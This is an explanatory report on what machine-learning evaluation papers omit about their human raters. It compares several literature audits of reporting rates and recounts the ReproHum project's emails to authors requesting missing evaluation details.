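# Missing details about human raters in machine-learning evaluation papers

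## How people rate models, and what a paper should say about them

Human evaluation means judging a machine-learning model by having people assess its outputs or use it. Researchers use it when no formula can determine whether an output is good, as with translations, summaries, chatbot replies and synthetic speech. The people who judge are called raters (papers also use evaluator, annotator, participant or listener). A rater gives an item (one thing to judge) a rating for some criterion, such as fluency or factual correctness. The authors average the ratings and report the result, often in one sentence such as "human raters preferred our system, 3.9 to 3.6" (an invented but typical example).

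Before relying on that sentence to pick a system, a reader would want to know:

- how many people rated, and who they were
- whether they knew the subject and spoke the language
- what the authors told them to look for, and whether they practised first
- which outputs they saw, and who picked those outputs
- how many ratings lie behind each average, and on what scale

Published papers often leave some of this out. In *HEDS 3.0*, the latest version of a standard form for recording such experiments, Belz and Thomson (2025) describe a common style of reporting in which a paper gives only the number of raters and the names of the criteria before presenting tables of mean ratings. They argue that nobody can assess from this whether the evaluation is sound or supports the paper's conclusions.

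Language models now do much of this rating, but human ratings are still the natural check on them. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers have tested text-generating systems since 1990, finds that model judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people) work well only in some cases, and that many researchers use them without checking whether they work in the case at hand. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, list known faults such as a bias towards longer answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers are presented. Simulated users can also mislead researchers. Reiter describes a study in which language models handled health queries well with a simulated user but much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

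Researchers also now want different things from raters. Current models almost always write fluently, so it has become less useful to ask whether a text reads well and more useful to ask whether it is accurate or leaves something out. Reiter sees more studies that ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems in a text. He also warns that crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms, may hand the job to a chatbot. Both developments make it more important to know who the raters were.

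### From outputs to an average

Suppose the 3.9 and the 3.6 belong to two systems that summarise news articles, one new and one older. Researchers can rarely have people rate every output, so they choose a sample. They should report how many outputs per system the raters saw and how those outputs were selected. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) separates random selection by a script, random selection that preserves some property such as sentence length, picking by hand with no particular rule, and picking by hand for variety. Taking every tenth output does not count as random. A score of 3.9 on fifty articles estimates how the system usually does if the articles were chosen at random, but not if the researchers chose ones they liked the look of.

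A paper also has to say what it counts as one item. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) defines an item as one output when raters score outputs separately, and as the whole set on the screen when they compare outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) drew forty claims at random, twenty from each of two datasets, and evaluated 120 explanations of them. That makes 120 items if raters score each explanation separately, and forty if they rank the three explanations of a claim side by side. The invented sentence is unclear on this point, because "preferred" suggests a side-by-side choice, while 3.9 and 3.6 look like averages of separate scores.

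The number of raters is the number of different individuals, and the type of rater is where they came from: crowd workers, students, colleagues, professionals, or the authors. An author has a stake in the new system winning and may recognise its style, and a colleague is not much more neutral. A rater often fits more than one label, since a paid student can also be an expert and a friend of the first author. Belz and Thomson therefore replaced a single question about the kind of rater with four, on expertise, payment, acquaintance with the authors, and whether any author took part.

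Expertise means knowledge that the task requires, such as a nurse's knowledge of intensive care when rating computer-written reports from the unit. A paper should state what the raters knew and how the researchers established it, because a ticked box marked "medical training" is weaker evidence than a licence the researchers looked up. The word "expert" alone is unreliable. When Belz and colleagues wrote to researchers who had reported using expert annotators, some of the experts turned out to be graduate students or the researchers' own colleagues. Such people may be able to judge grammar, but the word "expert" could lead readers to assume they were doctors or lawyers.

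*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) gives a fuller description of its raters. Fifteen counselling experts rated scripts of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Those who were not authors came from networks of practitioners of motivational interviewing, a counselling method, and all had to know the method and a rating scheme for it. They knew the sources of the scripts only as Moon, Star and Sun. The researchers also report that they assigned the simulated clients according to how much work each expert wanted, rather than at random. Reporting this exposes a weakness in the study, but it lets readers ask whether a lenient expert happened to get the easy clients.

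For native-speaker status, a paper should also say what language the raters spoke and how the researchers knew. Belz and colleagues class a crowd platform's country filter as self-report with limited control by the researchers, and they class recruitment at a university where the language is native the same way. How precisely to describe the language depends on the task. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of grammar in Quebec French, specifies that its raters are native speakers of Quebec French, since a Parisian might reject sentences that sound normal in Montreal. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026), on explaining new slang across cultures, states that 156 of its 160 native-speaker raters reported English as their native language, three reported English and Spanish, and one reported English and Telugu.

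A stated requirement is a poor substitute for such counts because raters may not meet it. *Vox-Profile* (2025) includes a test of written descriptions of voices, and the instruction screen told participants that they must be native speakers of English. The paper also reports that most of its roughly ten pilot participants were not. If it had included only the instruction screen, readers would have wrongly concluded that they were.

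Raters' age, gender and political views matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting them where judgments depend on social background, as with hate speech, and cautions against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data they do not need.

Instructions to raters define each criterion and each point on the scale. If the instruction is only "Rate fluency from 1 to 5", raters must decide for themselves whether a smooth but false sentence is fluent. Telling them to "judge the grammar only and ignore whether the facts are right" settles the question. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) advises researchers to report the exact questions and scale wording they used, because these affect the results. Researchers can also train raters before the task begins and give them practice items,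 whose ratings do not count. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) suggests practising on both very good and very bad outputs, so that raters settle on how to use the scale first.

Then the ratings come in, and two more numbers describe them: ratings per item (how many people judged each summary) and items per rater (how many summaries each person judged). Fifty articles with a summary from each system make 100 items. Three ratings on each make 300. Three people could have produced those 300 ratings by judging everything, or six people by judging fifty summaries each, or a hundred people by judging three each, and one rater's odd taste weighs very differently in the three designs. When everyone does the same amount of work, the four numbers obey a simple rule:

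items × ratings per item = raters × items per rater

Readers can then calculate any one of the four from the other three. This doesn't work if some raters do much more than others, as can happen with crowd workers, and the authors then need to give the range. They should also say whether they shuffled the outputs. Raters tire and change their standards as they go, so if every rater saw the older system's summaries last, the gap between the systems may be an order effect of the kind van der Lee and colleagues describe.

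A paper should say how it averaged its ratings, because the method can change the result by more than the gap between the two systems being compared. Suppose one rater gives ninety ratings that average 4.0 and another gives ten that average 2.0. Pooling all the ratings gives 3.8, while averaging the two raters' averages gives 3.0. Researchers may also drop raters who fail attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, and should report how many they dropped. An average also hides inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgment on the same item. An average of 3.9 can come from raters who nearly all chose 4, or from a group split between 5 and 2.

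### Not done, not reported, or not clear

Suppose the paper on news summaries doesn't mention training. A reader can't tell whether the raters received none or whether the researchers spent half an hour with each rater and cut the description to fit the page limit. An email to the researchers might recover a missing description, but if there was no training, the reader has to decide how much that matters.

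A paper can remove doubt about its raters with one sentence. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which concerns whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning, states in its accompanying form that raters did not need legal training because they all had background knowledge of the field. Readers may find that reason weak, but they know what happened.

The ambiguity also affects any audit, a systematic count of which details a set of papers reports. Kunilovskaya and colleagues record the same "no" whether a paper never mentions rater training or says that raters received none. They say explicitly that they do not treat missing reporting as evidence that a practice was absent, and their figures should be read with the same caution.

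Vague wording is harder to spot than a missing detail because the paper does include some text on the point. The pairs below are invented and describe one possible version of the news-summary evaluation.

| Detail | Too vague to act on | Specific enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rated | "a subset of the test set" | 50 random articles, two summaries each, with the files online |
| Number of raters | "several annotators" | 6 people |
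| Ratings per item, items per rater | "multiple judgments per summary" | 3 ratings per summary, 50 summaries per rater |
| Type of rater | "human judges" | Paid students at the authors' university, none of them authors |
| Expertise | "experts" | Final-year journalism students, confirmed from course records |
| Native-speaker status | "fluent speakers" | All native speakers of English, by their own account |
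| Training and practice items | "we trained the raters" | A 20-minute call, then 5 practice summaries |
| Instructions | "we asked about fluency" | Full text in the appendix, with each scale point defined |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues had two people independently extract the same details from the same papers. The two agreed on whether a paper gave the raters' ages in 98.6% of rating tasks, but on the raters' level of expertise in only 52.1% and on the total number of items in 49.3%. Part of the disagreement about expertise may come from the coding scheme, which asked for a judgment of high or medium, but recording an item total should require no such judgment. The researchers attribute low agreement mainly to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers.

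Writers have trouble noticing their own vagueness because they know what they meant. Belz and colleagues observe that researchers could go through a detailed form and feel that their paper covered every question, but still have written too generally for anyone else to be sure of the answers. They suggest having a third party fill in the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck.

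### Interpreting a result and checking it

How much a gap matters depends on what the reader is trying to do. Interpreting a result means working out to whom and what it applies. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for describing evaluations of systems that people use, gives the example of a tutoring program for students. Teachers who rate it are experts but not intended users, and students are the reverse. High marks from teachers suggest that the lessons are sound but don't show whether students can follow them. Van der Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert judgments predicted those of ordinary readers only to a limited extent. To interpret the 3.9, then, a reader needs to know the type of rater, their expertise and language, the criterion, and how the researchers chose the articles.

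Checking a result means recomputing it or repeating it. Recomputing requires the individual ratings and the averaging rule, but no new raters. Repeating requires new raters and nearly everything else from the original: the outputs, the exact instructions, the practice items and the recruitment method. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) draws on earlier work to distinguish between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In the running example, the value is 3.9, the finding is that the new system scored higher than the old one, and the conclusion might be that the new training method produces better summaries. New raters' scores will seldom average 3.9 again, but they reproduce the finding if the new system still scores higher.

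Interpreting a result and repeating a study can require different details. Knowing whether the raters were authors helps a great deal with interpretation, but someone repeating the study would want other raters anyway. Most readers have little interest in the layout of the rating screen, though a faithful repeat depends on it. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to make checking harder. Reiter notes that some now keep test data private so that it does not end up in the training data of future models. They can still describe their raters in full, which would help a reader interpret the result even without being able to repeat it.

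## How often published papers omit each detail

The audits below come from natural language processing (NLP), and even in that field few researchers study reporting. Dhar and colleagues sorted 192 papers on evaluation methods from the field's main archive by topic and found only 17 about reporting.

Two audits from June 2026 give the fullest picture. For the first, Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers published at six NLP venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation", "annotator" and "crowdsourcing". They ended up with 1,603 papers. They then counted tasks instead of papers, defining a task as one set of instructions applied to one set of data. A paper in which students write summaries and editors then rate them has two tasks. The papers contain 2,667 tasks in total. People rated a model's outputs in only about half of these (1,423).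 In most of the others, they labelled data for a new dataset or did the model's task themselves to provide a human score for comparison.

Hand-coding just 72 tasks took staff time worth about €6,300, so for the full set the researchers had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and fill in a form about every task in it. They tested the model on the 72 hand-coded tasks.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, covered fewer papers and read them themselves. They looked only at long-form generation, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies, and excluded translation and computer code. They used keyword searches and three language models to narrow 9,172 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 down to 1,891 that seemed to include a human evaluation of such text. Five of the researchers took a sample of 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, and discarded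 72 that did not qualify. They answered 37 questions about each of the remaining 284, and 20 of those questions make up their core list of details a paper can report.

### Numbers of raters and outputs

Most papers report the number of items. Kunilovskaya and colleagues find it reported for 86.0% of tasks, and Mei and colleagues find it in 85% of papers.

It is less certain how often papers report the number of raters. The rate is 63% of tasks, calculated from counts published by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, while Mei and colleagues found the number in 77% of papers. An earlier review by Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, found it in 144 of 173 papers (83%). Among papers that give a number, the median is three raters in both Mei's and Bojic's samples.

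Some of the spread between 63% and 83% arises because one audit counted tasks and the others counted papers. Suppose one paper describes a single evaluation and gives the number of raters, and another describes three and gives the number only for the first. Mei and colleagues looked only at the first evaluation in each paper, so they would score both papers as reporting it. Counting by task gives a rate of two out of four. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also told their model to split tasks when in doubt, so even a minor evaluation described in one paragraph gets its own row in the data. The years covered also affect the rate, which is 68% among their tasks from 2022 onwards.

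Bojic and colleagues' figure may be high because of how they found their papers. They searched Google Scholar for "human evaluation" at five conferences and got 203 results covering more than four years. These can only be a fraction of the relevant papers, since Mei and colleagues' filters selected 196 papers on long-form generation alone from a single 2023 conference. Papers that rank highly for the phrase "human evaluation" probably describe their evaluations more fully than most.

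Papers report the other two quantities in the equation for ratings less often. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers gave the number of ratings per item for 65% of tasks and the number of items per rater for only 23%, though readers can sometimes calculate the number of items per rater from the other quantities.

Papers also often don't explain how the researchers chose the outputs or why they chose that many. In Bojic and colleagues' review, 103 of the 173 papers used random sampling and six described another method, which leaves 64 unaccounted for. Mei and colleagues found sample sizes from 10 to 23,040 outputs, with a median of 170. None of the papers they reviewed used a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

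### Who the raters were

The two 2026 audits give very different figures for how often papers report where raters came from, because they looked for different things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accepted any specific description, such as "crowd workers", "students" or "experts", and found recruitment reported for 90.4% of tasks. Mei and colleagues looked for the recruitment channel, such as the crowd platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found that 65% of papers don't name a platform. A paper whose raters were three in-house doctoral students may have no channel to name. Crowd workers did only 31% of the tasks in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data, so a missing platform will often not be an omission.

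The 86.5% that Kunilovskaya and colleagues give for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that the language model classified as needing no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. They counted these tasks as "reported", so a paper could get credit for expertise without mentioning it. Of the other 1,606 tasks, where expertise could matter, papers describe it for 1,245, or 78%. That is 47% of all 2,667 tasks.

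Bojic and colleagues found some information about the raters' background in 122 of 173 papers (71%). This category is also loose, since a paper qualified if it distinguished experts from non-experts, named a platform or set a minimum standard for crowd workers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the raters' language reported for only 24.0% of tasks, although they counted raters as native speakers if the paper gave an ethnicity that matched the language. Even among papers on subjects such as hate speech and humour, where a rater's background can change the judgment, fewer than 35% state whether the raters were native speakers. The researchers did not record which language each task was in, so their data can't show whether papers on smaller languages report this more often.

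Mei and colleagues write that 29% of papers report no demographic information about raters, and they list language as reported in 27%. The wording suggests that this is 27% of the papers that give some demographic information, which would be about 19% of all papers. If so, the two audits roughly agree, at one task in four and one paper in five.

Papers report raters' age and gender even less often, for 5% and 6% of tasks in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' counts. The model marked education as reported for 1,064 tasks (40%), but the researchers had told it to do so whenever it classed the raters as highly expert, and it classed them that way for 855 tasks. Up to four fifths of the 40% could therefore come from this rule rather than from papers that give a rater's degree or field of study.

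### What the raters were told

Kunilovskaya and colleagues find instructions for 34.1% of tasks, and Mei and colleagues find them for about 52% of papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues were stricter, counting only instructions complete enough for someone else to repeat the task, for example in an appendix or at a link. They did not count a paragraph of description in the main text, whereas Mei and colleagues counted any account of the instructions. Dates also explain a little of the gap, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues' rate for 2022 to 2025 is 40%. Readers may also have to look in the appendix, which contains everything about the human evaluation in a fifth of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed.

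*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from the main text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The review followed up complaints, by van der Lee and colleagues among others, that papers left out the numbers of raters, outputs and ratings. It counted each criterion in a paper as a separate evaluation, for a total of 478. The papers omitted the question that raters answered for 311 of these evaluations, did not define the criterion for 279, and did not name it for 98.

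Howcroft and colleagues also used the other information in each paper to work out what the raters had judged. They found that "fluency" referred to 15 different things or combinations of things, including grammar, readability and resemblance to human writing. A reader who compares fluency scores from two of these papers may therefore be comparing grammar with something else.

More recently, Mei and colleagues found that 98% of papers name the criteria, their highest rate for any detail. But giving only a name caused the confusion over fluency, and just 52% of the papers give any reason for choosing their criteria.

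Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that training was the least reported of the main details in their audit, at 18.7% of tasks. They counted practice rounds, trial tasks and earlier experience with the rating software as training. Mei and colleagues found that 22% of papers described some procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, such as training or a pilot study, but they did not ask about training separately.

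The table compares the rates. An asterisk marks a figure calculated for this report from the published counts or percentages, and a dash means the researchers give no rate.

| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: 2,667 tasks, 2018–2025 | Mei and colleagues: 284 papers, 2024–2025 | Bojic and colleagues: 173 papers, 2019–2023 | Howcroft and colleagues: 478 evaluations, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
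| Number of raters | 63%* | 77% | 83% | – |
| Number of items | 86% | 85% | – | – |
| Ratings per item | 65%* | – | – | – |
| Items per rater | 23%* | – | – | – |
| Where raters came from | 90% (any group) | 35% (platform) | – | – |
| Expertise or background | 87%, or 47%* if only stated expertise counts | 71% (any demographic detail) | 71% | – |
| Language | 24% | about 19%* | – | – |
| Training | 19% | 22% (any quality procedure) | – | – |
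| Instructions | 34% (enough to repeat the task) | 52% (any account) | – | 35%* (question put to raters) |
| Definition of the criterion | – | – | – | 42%* |
| Payment | 56%* | 29% | – | – |
| Inter-rater agreement | 40%* | 46% | 34% | – |

The figures in the payment row also follow different rules. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count unpaid work, including authors rating their own data, as reported compensation. Without unpaid work, their figure falls to 42%. In the agreement row, some of the missing values are legitimate because a task with one rater per item has no agreement to measure. Mei and colleagues' proportions correspond to whole numbers of papers only if they divided by 282 instead of 284, but the difference is too small to affect the table.

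### From single details to whole descriptions

Rates for single details don't show how complete any one paper is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore also give each task a score:

score = details reported ÷ details that apply to the task

In the earlier news-summary example, six paid students gave three ratings to each of 100 summaries. Ten details apply to every task: the instructions, recruitment, training, expertise, language, education, number of raters, number of items, payment, and whether the researchers discarded any ratings. Ratings per item and a measure of agreement also apply here, which makes twelve. Screening of crowd workers isn't counted because there were none, and neither is the number of items per rater, because a reader can calculate it. Age and gender count only when the topic is socially sensitive. If the paper reports recruitment, expertise, payment, the number of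 raters, the number of items and the ratings per item, it scores 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

The adjustment makes it fairer to compare a small expert study with a large crowd study. But every detail carries the same weight, so mentioning that the students were paid raises the score as much as describing their training. Two papers that both score 0.5 can therefore omit details of quite different importance to a reader.

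Mei and colleagues count how many of 20 details each paper reports. The median paper reports seven, only five papers report more than 13, and none reports all 20. The researchers expect only 15 or 16 of the details to apply to most studies, and by that standard the median paper reports a little under half. Their list also includes the power analysis, which no paper could report because nobody did one.

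In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 papers on style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style, such as a more polite one. Of these papers, 68 included a human evaluation, and the reviewers judged 67 of the 68 descriptions inadequate. An adequate description had to include seven details: the raters' background, the number of raters, the number of raters per sample, the raters' compensation, how the data was selected, the questionnaire design and the rating scale.

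Most papers will fail a requirement to give all seven details, even when each detail is fairly common. If each detail appeared in 55% of papers, independently of the others, about one paper in 66 would give all seven (0.55^7 ≈ 0.015). The failure of 67 out of 68 style-transfer papers is therefore compatible with a typical paper giving about half of the details a reader needs.

To work out how many items each rater judged, a reader needs the number of raters, the number of items and the number of ratings per item. According to the table, papers give these for 63%, 86% and 65% of tasks, respectively. The share of tasks with all three could be as low as 14%, if no task lacks more than one of them, or as high as 63%, if every task that has the number of raters also has the other two. Most published rates cover one detail at a time, so they can't narrow this range.

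Ostheimer and colleagues also checked whether papers had released their ratings, and five of the 68 had. Releasing the ratings may matter more for checking a result than anything in the table, since a reader with the individual ratings could count the ratings per item and measure agreement even if the paper mentioned neither.

### Model evaluations get less description than datasets

Kunilovskaya and colleagues find that, in every year of their data, papers describe the people who build a dataset more fully than the people who evaluate a model. Papers more often omit details of recruitment, payment, training and quality control for the evaluators.

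They tested this with a regression, a statistical model that separates the effect of a task's purpose from the effect of its year. The outcome was whether the paper reported at least one of four things: how the researchers settled disagreements, whether they filtered the ratings afterwards, whether they trained the raters, and a measure of agreement. Dataset tasks were far more likely to have at least one of these than model evaluations, with tasks that measured human performance in between. The year of publication made little difference once the regression accounted for purpose.

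Part of the difference between dataset papers and evaluation papers could come from how they use ratings. People building a dataset need one final label for each item, so they have to settle disagreements and will usually describe how, whereas people evaluating a model can average the ratings. But the researchers found the same pattern for recruitment and payment, which this doesn't explain. They suggest that some evaluations leave out where the raters came from because the raters were the authors. Another plausible explanation is that a dataset is the main product of its paper and others will ask where the labels came from, while a human evaluation is often just one of several supporting results.

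The overall rates therefore overstate how often model evaluations report these details. For example, the 18.7% for training is an average over all kinds of tasks, and the rate for evaluations alone must be lower.

These omissions matter more now that researchers use human ratings to test model judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used several language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. Model judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. For long-form generation, Mei and colleagues' figures work out to human evaluation in 61% of papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 2025 shares match, although only one of the counts includes translation.

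Yang and colleagues report that 16% of papers in 2025 explicitly compared a model judge with human ratings. Their wording suggests that this is a share of all the year's papers. If so, roughly a third of the papers that used a model judge made this comparison.

Mei and colleagues also report that this use of human ratings is growing, but their evidence is weak. People and a model judge rated the same criteria in 4% of papers at one large conference in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. A language model extracted these answers, and in a test it got this question right only 76% of the time, so its errors could explain the swings. Yang and colleagues' figures are better evidence that researchers now often use people to check model judges.

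Among the papers they coded by hand, Mei and colleagues saw no clear sign that papers using people to check a judge described those people any better than other papers did. If a paper reports that its judge agrees well with "human annotators", but those annotators were two of its authors, the judge may have learned only those authors' taste. Other researchers who adopt the judge because of that result inherit the problem, with no way to see it.

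### How reliable the counts are

All these rates depend on someone deciding whether a paper contains a detail. Over all the questions in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' test set, two people coding the same task gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance matches, was 0.585, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The language model matched the final, agreed answers 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.606, so it did about as well as another person would have.

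How much these errors affect a rate depends on the question. The model chose the same recruitment category as the human coders in only 59% of tasks. But if it chose "authors" and the humans chose "mixed", both answers still count as reported, so the 90.4% figure could still be accurate. The training question has a yes-or-no answer, so every error changes the count. The model disagreed with the human answer in eight of 64 tasks (12.5%). If it made errors at that rate throughout, all in one direction, the true figure for training could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%, which is still a minority.

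The test set was also easier than the full collection. The researchers started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because the coders could not settle how many tasks a paper contained or because it contained more than three difficult tasks. The model's performance on the most confusing papers is therefore unknown. Papers on open-ended generation, which rely heavily on human evaluation, made up 44% of the full collection but only 10% of the test set.

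Mei and colleagues checked their coders on five papers. Agreement was 81% on yes-or-no questions, with a chance-corrected value of 0.51. One person then coded each paper, and a lead author rechecked 105 of them. Their paper includes a model paragraph, based on their own study, to show how briefly authors can report such details. That paragraph gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same check. The difference is small, but it shows how easy it is to misreport these numbers, even in a paper about reporting.

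They also tried a language model, but it matched the human coders only 50% of the time on whether a paper includes instructions for raters, so they left that question to people. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' newer model reached 72% on a similar question. Instructions are therefore one of the details in the table for which a difference of a few points between audits means little.

Howcroft and colleagues perhaps had the hardest coding task, because they had to decide what each criterion actually meant. When nine researchers coded this separately, their agreement was only 0.12 (alpha). The five who agreed best with the others reached 0.25, even after two rounds of work on the coding rules. In the final round, each paper still took them 25 to 30 minutes on average. Counting missing questions and definitions required less interpretation, so those counts are probably more reliable than the figure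 of 15 meanings for fluency.

The choice of papers is a separate source of error. A search of titles and abstracts favours papers in which human judgment plays a large part and misses those that mention it once near the end. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 involved human annotation. Where the rates differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18. The gaps went in both directions, but the researchers warn that their rates may make reporting across the field look better than it is.

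Other fields may report these details more or less often. According to Mei and colleagues, a 2025 review of human evaluation in healthcare by Awasthi and colleagues found a similar lack of standard practice. Audits of speech research and visual benchmarks look at somewhat different details.

### What counting can and cannot show

These numbers are safest for comparisons within a single audit, because the same people applied the same rules to every detail. For example, papers give the number of items far more often than they describe training, and only very large errors could reverse that. Comparing one audit with another is much riskier, since the gap between 90% and 35% for recruitment came almost entirely from differences in the question asked.

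Counting how many papers report a detail also doesn't show whether the detail is true or useful. Both 2026 audits would credit a paper for calling its raters "experts", even if they were graduate students, as Belz and colleagues sometimes found. Mei and colleagues say that they gave credit for any information at all and that their results therefore understate the problem.

A low reporting rate does not show that an omission does harm. Papers state the raters' language for about a quarter of tasks, but it would take experiments to find out whether native speakers would have given different scores, and the answer may vary with the task. A less common omission can be more serious. For example, papers don't state the number of items for 14% of tasks, and some of those results may rest on ten examples.

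The audits cover only what authors published. Finding out whether the missing details still exist requires asking the people who ran the study.

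## What happened when researchers asked authors for the details

ReproHum, a project run from the University of Aberdeen with more than 20 partner laboratories, set out to learn which kinds of human evaluation give similar results when other people repeat them. Two laboratories were to repeat each evaluation the project chose, which required details that papers tend to leave out. Belz and colleagues therefore collected a set of papers, noted what each one reported about its raters, and emailed the authors for the rest. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, includes the text of the emails and checks the main estimate on a second sample.

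### The papers they started with

In July 2022 the researchers searched the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its journal, TACL, for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 and removed 61, which left 116. Most of the 61 did not report a new human evaluation of a system's outputs. Another six would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, and nine either followed people over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors.

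From the papers and their supplementary material, the researchers could not tell what type of rater took part in 37 of the 116 papers, how many raters there were in 59, or how many ratings they gave in 15. The figure of 15 is lenient because the researchers accepted a rough estimate of the number of ratings. Very few papers explained clearly how their systems, datasets, items and raters related to each other.

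By this count, only 49% of papers gave the number of raters, well below the 63% to 83% in the audits. This may be because Belz and colleagues wanted a number they could use to rerun the study, and so did not count ambiguous statements. The search terms may also have affected the figure, because the search would have missed papers that only call their raters "annotators" or "judges". It is hard to say whether those papers describe their raters better or worse.

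Belz and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% of the 116 papers, so five at most, could be repeated from public information alone. To check this, they drew 20 papers at random from a larger set of 631, which also covered EMNLP, another large conference. They looked in particular for the outputs that raters saw and the screen or form that raters filled in. One paper supplied both, and three supplied only one. One in 20 is again 5%, but if the true share were 15%, a sample that small would still contain one such paper or none about one time in six, so the original 116 papers are better evidence.

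### From 116 emails to 15 papers

The first email explained the project and asked the authors of each paper for four things:

- the system outputs that raters saw
- the interface, form or document that raters completed, ideally the exact one
- the number and type of raters
- the total cost of the study

The outputs that the first raters judged are especially hard to replace. Rerunning the old system requires its code and model, and the new outputs might differ.

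If nobody answered, the researchers sent a second email and then a third, at least a week apart. When an address no longer worked, they searched for a newer one or tried the next author, and they found a working address for all but one paper. A professor sent the third email, but most replies had come from the first two.

| Stage | Papers left | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers emailed the authors | 116 | – |
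| An author replied | 45 | 71 papers: no reply |
| The author gave enough information to go on | 20 (28 experiments) | 16: author could not send the outputs or interface; 8: correspondence stalled; 1: too different from the others |
| Every recorded detail was clear | 15 (20 experiments) | 5 papers (8 experiments): details still missing |

An experiment here means one human evaluation, and a paper can contain several. The 13% in the workshop paper's abstract is the last row divided by the first:

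15 ÷ 116 = 12.9%

The companion paper gives 17%, which is 20 ÷ 115, with the one unusual paper left out of the total. That figure appears in a sentence about experiments with no unclear details, but the 20 experiments came from only 15 papers, so the share of papers is again 13%. The paper's abstract rounds the share up to "about 20%". The 13% is the safest of the three figures, but it is still only the share of papers with the minimum information needed to attempt a repeat.

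Leaving out the 15 expensive or specialist studies can't have changed the result much. Even if all their authors had sent full information, the share with complete details would have risen to only 23% (30 out of 131). But the findings apply mainly to fairly cheap evaluations with non-specialist raters, and over 90% of the papers dealt with English.

Authors who replied but couldn't help most often said that they had left the position they held at the time, usually as graduate students, and that nobody had kept the files. Some authors in commercial research groups could not share material for business reasons. Nobody surveyed the authors who didn't reply, so the reasons are unknown for those 71 papers. Reiter, who helped lead the project and had seen similar behaviour elsewhere, suspects in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023) that many NLP researchers think of papers mainly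 as additions to a CV. Some may also have lost their files, and others may not have welcomed an email saying that two laboratories would rerun their evaluation.

An earlier study suggests that the problem extends beyond human evaluation. For *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* (2018), Wieling, Rawee and van Noord wrote in 2017 to authors whose ACL papers from 2011 and 2016 lacked a working link to their code or data. They received the code they asked for in 18% of cases for the 2011 papers and 36% for the 2016 papers. Authors gave much the same explanations: they had changed jobs, lost the files or used company tools they couldn't share. In 17 cases, authors promised the code but never sent it.

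Wieling and colleagues got more answers. About 36% of their requests for 2011 code and 23% of those for 2016 code went unanswered, compared with requests about 61% of the papers in the ReproHum study. It may have helped that a former ACL president co-signed their emails, or that they sent their reminder to every author of a paper instead of one. The gap between the two years also suggests that researchers get more replies if they ask soon after publication. The 2016 papers were only about a year old at the time, while some of ReproHum's were at least four years old.

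### What the replies filled in

The companion paper counts how many experiments had a clear answer for each detail, first in the random sample, using only public information, and then among the 28 experiments whose authors helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (of 26 experiments) | Clear with authors' help (of 28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Ratings per item | 19 | 28 |
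| Type of rater | 14 | 26 |
| Number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Items per rater | 13 | 24 |
| Kind of expertise | 10 | 28 |
| Whether raters had to be native speakers | 10 | 24 |
| Definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions beyond the basics | 3 | 23 |
| Practice items | 2 | 24 |
| Training session | 1 | 24 |

The two columns cover different sets of experiments, so comparing them doesn't measure exactly what the emails achieved. The largest differences are still too big to attribute to chance. Authors could usually say what instructions and training raters had received, which the published record almost never made clear.

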